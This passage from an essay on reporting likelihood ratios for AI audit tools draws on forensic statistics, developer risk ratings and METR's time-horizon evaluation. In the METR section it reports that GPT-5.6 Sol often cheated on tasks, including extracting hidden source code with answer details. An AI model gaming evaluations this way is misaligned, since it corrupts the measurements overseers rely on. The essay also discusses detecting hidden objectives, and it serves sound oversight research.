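Some DNA software, such as STRmix, has given its users only a lower bound. LRCFS, a forensic research centre at the University of Dundee, describes a similar practice, in which the expert chooses the value closest to 1 in a reasonable range. The reader can't tell whether such a figure is low because it is cautious or because the evidence is weak. A lower bound of about 10 could come from the running example, where the integrated ratio is 36, or from a tool that flagged 900 of 1,000 model organisms and 73 of 1,000 clean controls, where the integrated ratio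 is 12.

### Words instead of numbers

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a verbal scale based on the guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). A ratio from 2 to 10 is "weak support" for the first proposition relative to the second, 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 is "strong". Two higher grades begin at 10,000 and one million. Under the guideline, the expert assigns the number first and then looks up the word.

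A verbal scale can usefully hide disagreements that hardly matter. Flat, weighted and Jeffreys priors give ratios of 36, 55 and 72 in the running example, and all three count as moderate support. But "moderate support" also covers differences that could change a decision. If the prior odds are 1 to 20, a ratio of 10 gives a 33% probability of a breach, while a ratio just below 100 gives 83%. The credible interval in the running example overlaps four grades, from weak to strong.

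Morrison and colleagues also argue that "moderate support" does not express a likelihood ratio, because it does not compare the probability of the evidence under the two propositions. A verbal likelihood ratio would be "the flag is more probable if the system has the trait than if it does not". They found no experiment that tested this kind of wording.

### What the counts leave out

A ratio based on validation counts can leave out the details of the case, as Alice's ratio for the fingerprint did. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* calls this problem "feature agnosticism".

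The same problem could arise when an AI agent audits a model and returns a transcript with its flag. The model might describe its hidden objective in detail in one transcript and only give an odd answer in another, but the ratio calculated from the counts would be the same for both flags. The expert could attach the transcript, but could not say how much it should change the ratio without knowing how often such transcripts come from misaligned models and how often they come from clean ones.

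### Should a ratio come with a measure of its uncertainty?

Taylor and Balding say that courts increasingly want to know how reliable expert opinion is. They accept that error rates and confidence intervals can be useful when experts claim to identify the source of a trace. But they object to the demand for the same measures from experts who report likelihood ratios, because they think these ratios already include the uncertainty. A regulator that saw both the ratio of 36 and its wide interval might correct twice for the small number of controls.

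An audit tool falls partly on each side of this distinction. Its flag is a categorical verdict, like an examiner's identification, so error rates are an appropriate measure of its performance. The expert then uses those rates to calculate a likelihood ratio. An auditor could therefore follow Taylor and Balding's advice about the ratio and still publish the counts used to calculate it.

They would rather have experts use sensitivity analysis to arrive at a ratio that is informative and not unfair to defendants. An expert could do this privately and report only the final ratio. But deciding which ratio is fair involves judging whose doubts should count, and a regulator or an accused developer may want to dispute that judgement. Publishing the alternative ratios would let them do so.

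### What do laypeople understand?

The 2025 review examined 17 papers that presented likelihood ratios to people and measured how they responded. For many of the studies, the reviewers could calculate an *effective likelihood ratio*, which is a person's odds after hearing the evidence divided by their odds beforehand. For example, someone who moves from odds of 1 to 10 to odds of 2 to 1 has used an effective ratio of 20, whatever ratio the expert stated.

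Participants usually gave the evidence much less weight than Bayes' rule requires. A stated likelihood ratio of one million often produced a median effective ratio below ten. Explaining likelihood ratios did not clearly help. In one experiment, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who did not. These figures leave out people whose answers could equally have come from the prosecutor's fallacy.

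A low effective ratio may reflect doubt about the evidence rather than misunderstanding. In another experiment, people gave the same ratio less weight when it came from shoe marks than when it came from DNA, perhaps because they doubted that shoe marks could be such strong evidence. Readers who distrust audit tools might reasonably give less weight to a ratio based on them.

The results also suggest that people may respond to large steps rather than to the exact ratio. Morrison and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for further testing, that readers may treat all ratios below some threshold between 100 and 450 much alike. If so, it would make little difference to a lay reader whether a report on the running example gave 13, 36 or 72.

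Verbal statements led more people to make a different error, which is to take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In one experiment, 64% of participants made this error when they read only a verbal statement, 32% when they also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% when they read a number. In the running example, an expert who put the lower bound of 9.9 into words would write "weak support", and many readers might take that as evidence that the system had not crossed the red line.

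However, people who read numbers seemed more likely to commit the prosecutor's fallacy. In one test, 86% of people who had read a numerical likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement containing the fallacy, compared with 26% of those who had read a verbal expression. The reviewers warn that participants may have accepted statements because the wording resembled what they had just read.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that the existing studies do not show which format is best. They recommend that future studies focus on numerical ratios, support them with validation results, and include groups that deliberate. The answers in all 17 papers came from individuals, so they are a poor guide to how a jury or a committee of regulators would respond.

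### Have researchers tested intervals on readers?

None of the 17 papers presented an interval around a likelihood ratio, and no other published experiment seems to have tested one on jurors or officials. Sjerps's warnings that an interval may confuse people, and that leaving it out may too, therefore remain untested.

The nearest evidence concerns error rates. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) describes an experiment in which 738 people read about a murder case involving a fingerprint. Some read a likelihood ratio between 5 and 550,000, and others read that fingerprint examiners had judged 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs with an accuracy between 50% and 99%. Participants' estimates of the probability that the print was the defendant's rose more steeply with the examiners' accuracy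 than with the likelihood ratio.

That difference is weaker evidence for counts than it appears. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, and 99% corresponds to a ratio of 99. Someone who started with even odds and reasoned perfectly would therefore reach probabilities ranging from 50% to 99% across the counts, but only from 83% to nearly 100% across the ratios. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of evidence were not equally strong.

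In their more informative second experiment, some of the 499 participants read both a ratio of 5.5 million and the examiners' test results. Estimates averaged 89% when the examiners were 99% accurate and 65% when they were 63% accurate, and adding the ratio made no significant difference. Participants were sensible to rely on the test results, because an examiner who often makes mistakes cannot justify a ratio in the millions. In an earlier study by Koehler and colleagues, an error rate stated in a single sentence had no effect on verdicts. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people may use an error rate more readily when they learn how researchers measured it.

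In another experiment, mock jurors gave fingerprint evidence less weight after receiving jury instructions that included information about error rates, according to CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics.

These findings support including the counts in a report on an audit tool. But in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, every group that was given counts saw results from 200 tests, so the experiments could not show whether people trust a small validation set less than a large one. Researchers could test this by giving readers the same error rates, measured on either 60 or 6,000 models, with and without an interval.

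### How AI developers state confidence

Anthropic grades risk in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeated the company's judgement that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed "very low" alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". The rating was still "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

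Anthropic explained that it changed its rating on 1 September because it had become more uncertain after learning of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its rating thus works like an integrated likelihood ratio, because uncertainty changes the rating itself instead of appearing as a range around it. Without Anthropic's explanation, a reader could not tell whether the company had found new evidence of danger or lost confidence in its earlier evidence of safety.

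The same verbal rating can also cover different risks in different documents. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that catastrophic risks "remain low", but that rating covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) grades individual claims. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about as "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given different kinds of evidence. Whether those four claims justify the stronger grade depends partly on how much their evidence overlaps, which the grades alone cannot show.

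OpenAI sorts models into capability tiers, which determine the safety controls it must have in place before it develops a model further or deploys it. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company placed its Astra model in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity. A tier is useful for deciding what to do, but it does not show how close a model is to the boundary or how confident the company is in the placement.

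### When assumptions matter more than sampling error

Outside evaluators sometimes give numbers with intervals. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

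GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to score because it often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
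| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Both alternative estimates lie outside the interval METR calculated with its standard method. That interval spans a factor of eight, while counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Someone who read only "11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40" would have missed the main source of uncertainty.

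The scoring rule can also affect the sampling error. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval became very wide. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

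A similar choice could affect the running example. Suppose the tool had flagged three of the 40 controls, but its makers examined those flags and dismissed them as scoring errors. The integrated ratio is 36 if the investigators accept the corrections, 34 if they discard the three controls, and 9 if they count the flags as false alarms. A ratio of 9 lies just outside the 95% interval calculated from the corrected results. An expert should therefore state the scoring rule and give the ratio under any reasonable alternative.

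### A model paragraph

An expert could report the running example in one paragraph. The version below adds details that the example left open, including that the 40 controls came from eight base models with five variants each.

> The investigators compared the proposition that the system has the prohibited trait with the proposition that it does not. The audit tool flagged the system. Its makers had tested it on 20 models deliberately trained to have the trait and 40 models believed to lack it, and it flagged 18 of the 20 and none of the 40. The makers had not used these models to develop the tool, and they did not overrule any of its verdicts. On these results, a flag is about 36 times as probable if the system has the trait as if it does not. This likelihood ratio assumes that the 60 test models are independent and resemble the system, and that every detection rate and false-alarm rate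 was equally plausible before the tests. With another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, the ratio would be 72. The 40 clean models came from eight base models, and if verdicts on variants of the same base model have a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be 13. If there is a 5% chance that the results on clean models do not apply to this system, and the tool would then flag half of all clean systems like it, the ratio would be 18. With both the correlation and the 5% chance, it would be about 10. Nobody has tested the tool on a system known to have acquired the trait by accident, or on clean systems closely resembling this one. The ratio is not the probability that the system has the trait, which also depends on the other evidence. The developer checked this report for trade secrets but could not change its conclusions.

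The paragraph refers to the trait rather than the breach because the tool can detect only the trait. Lund and Iyer might ask which clean systems the second proposition covers, since the ratio depends on how many of them are unusual.

Neither side in the dispute over intervals needs to object to the counts, which let readers calculate their own ratio. Lund and Iyer would also want a separate row for each test. The sentence about development and overruled verdicts matters because either practice could make the tool look better than it is.

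Taroni and colleagues would accept an integrated ratio, but they might object if the expert chose flat priors because they are standard, without believing them. Morrison would accept a standard prior but would probably round the ratio to "about 40". The paragraph gives the ratio as 36 so that readers can check the calculation.

Subjectivists accept sensitivity analysis of the other assumptions, but would object if readers mistook "10 to 72" for a credible interval. Taylor and Balding might prefer the expert to use the alternative assumptions to choose a single ratio. Lund and Iyer would probably want the expert to try more alternatives.

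In *Admitting to uncertainty in the LR*, Curran called reporting the uncertainty best practice for now, and might object that the paragraph has no interval. The expert could add the interval from 9.9 to 1,400 and note that it covers only sampling error. Leaving it out loses little here, because the counts already show how few tests there were and the upper end depends heavily on the prior.

The guidance on voice comparison might not allow the expert to report a ratio at all without test data close enough to the case. An expert who does report one should at least state what was not tested, since the 5% in the paragraph is a guess. If the developer objects to that guess, it could provide clean systems of the same kind for testing.

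The model paragraph's second-to-last sentence guards against the prosecutor's fallacy, as the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance requires. Its last sentence follows the example of METR, which disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval before publication. The two had an informal understanding that the review was for confidentiality, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If a developer has the same power over an audit report, the expert should disclose that instead of using the model paragraph's last sentence.
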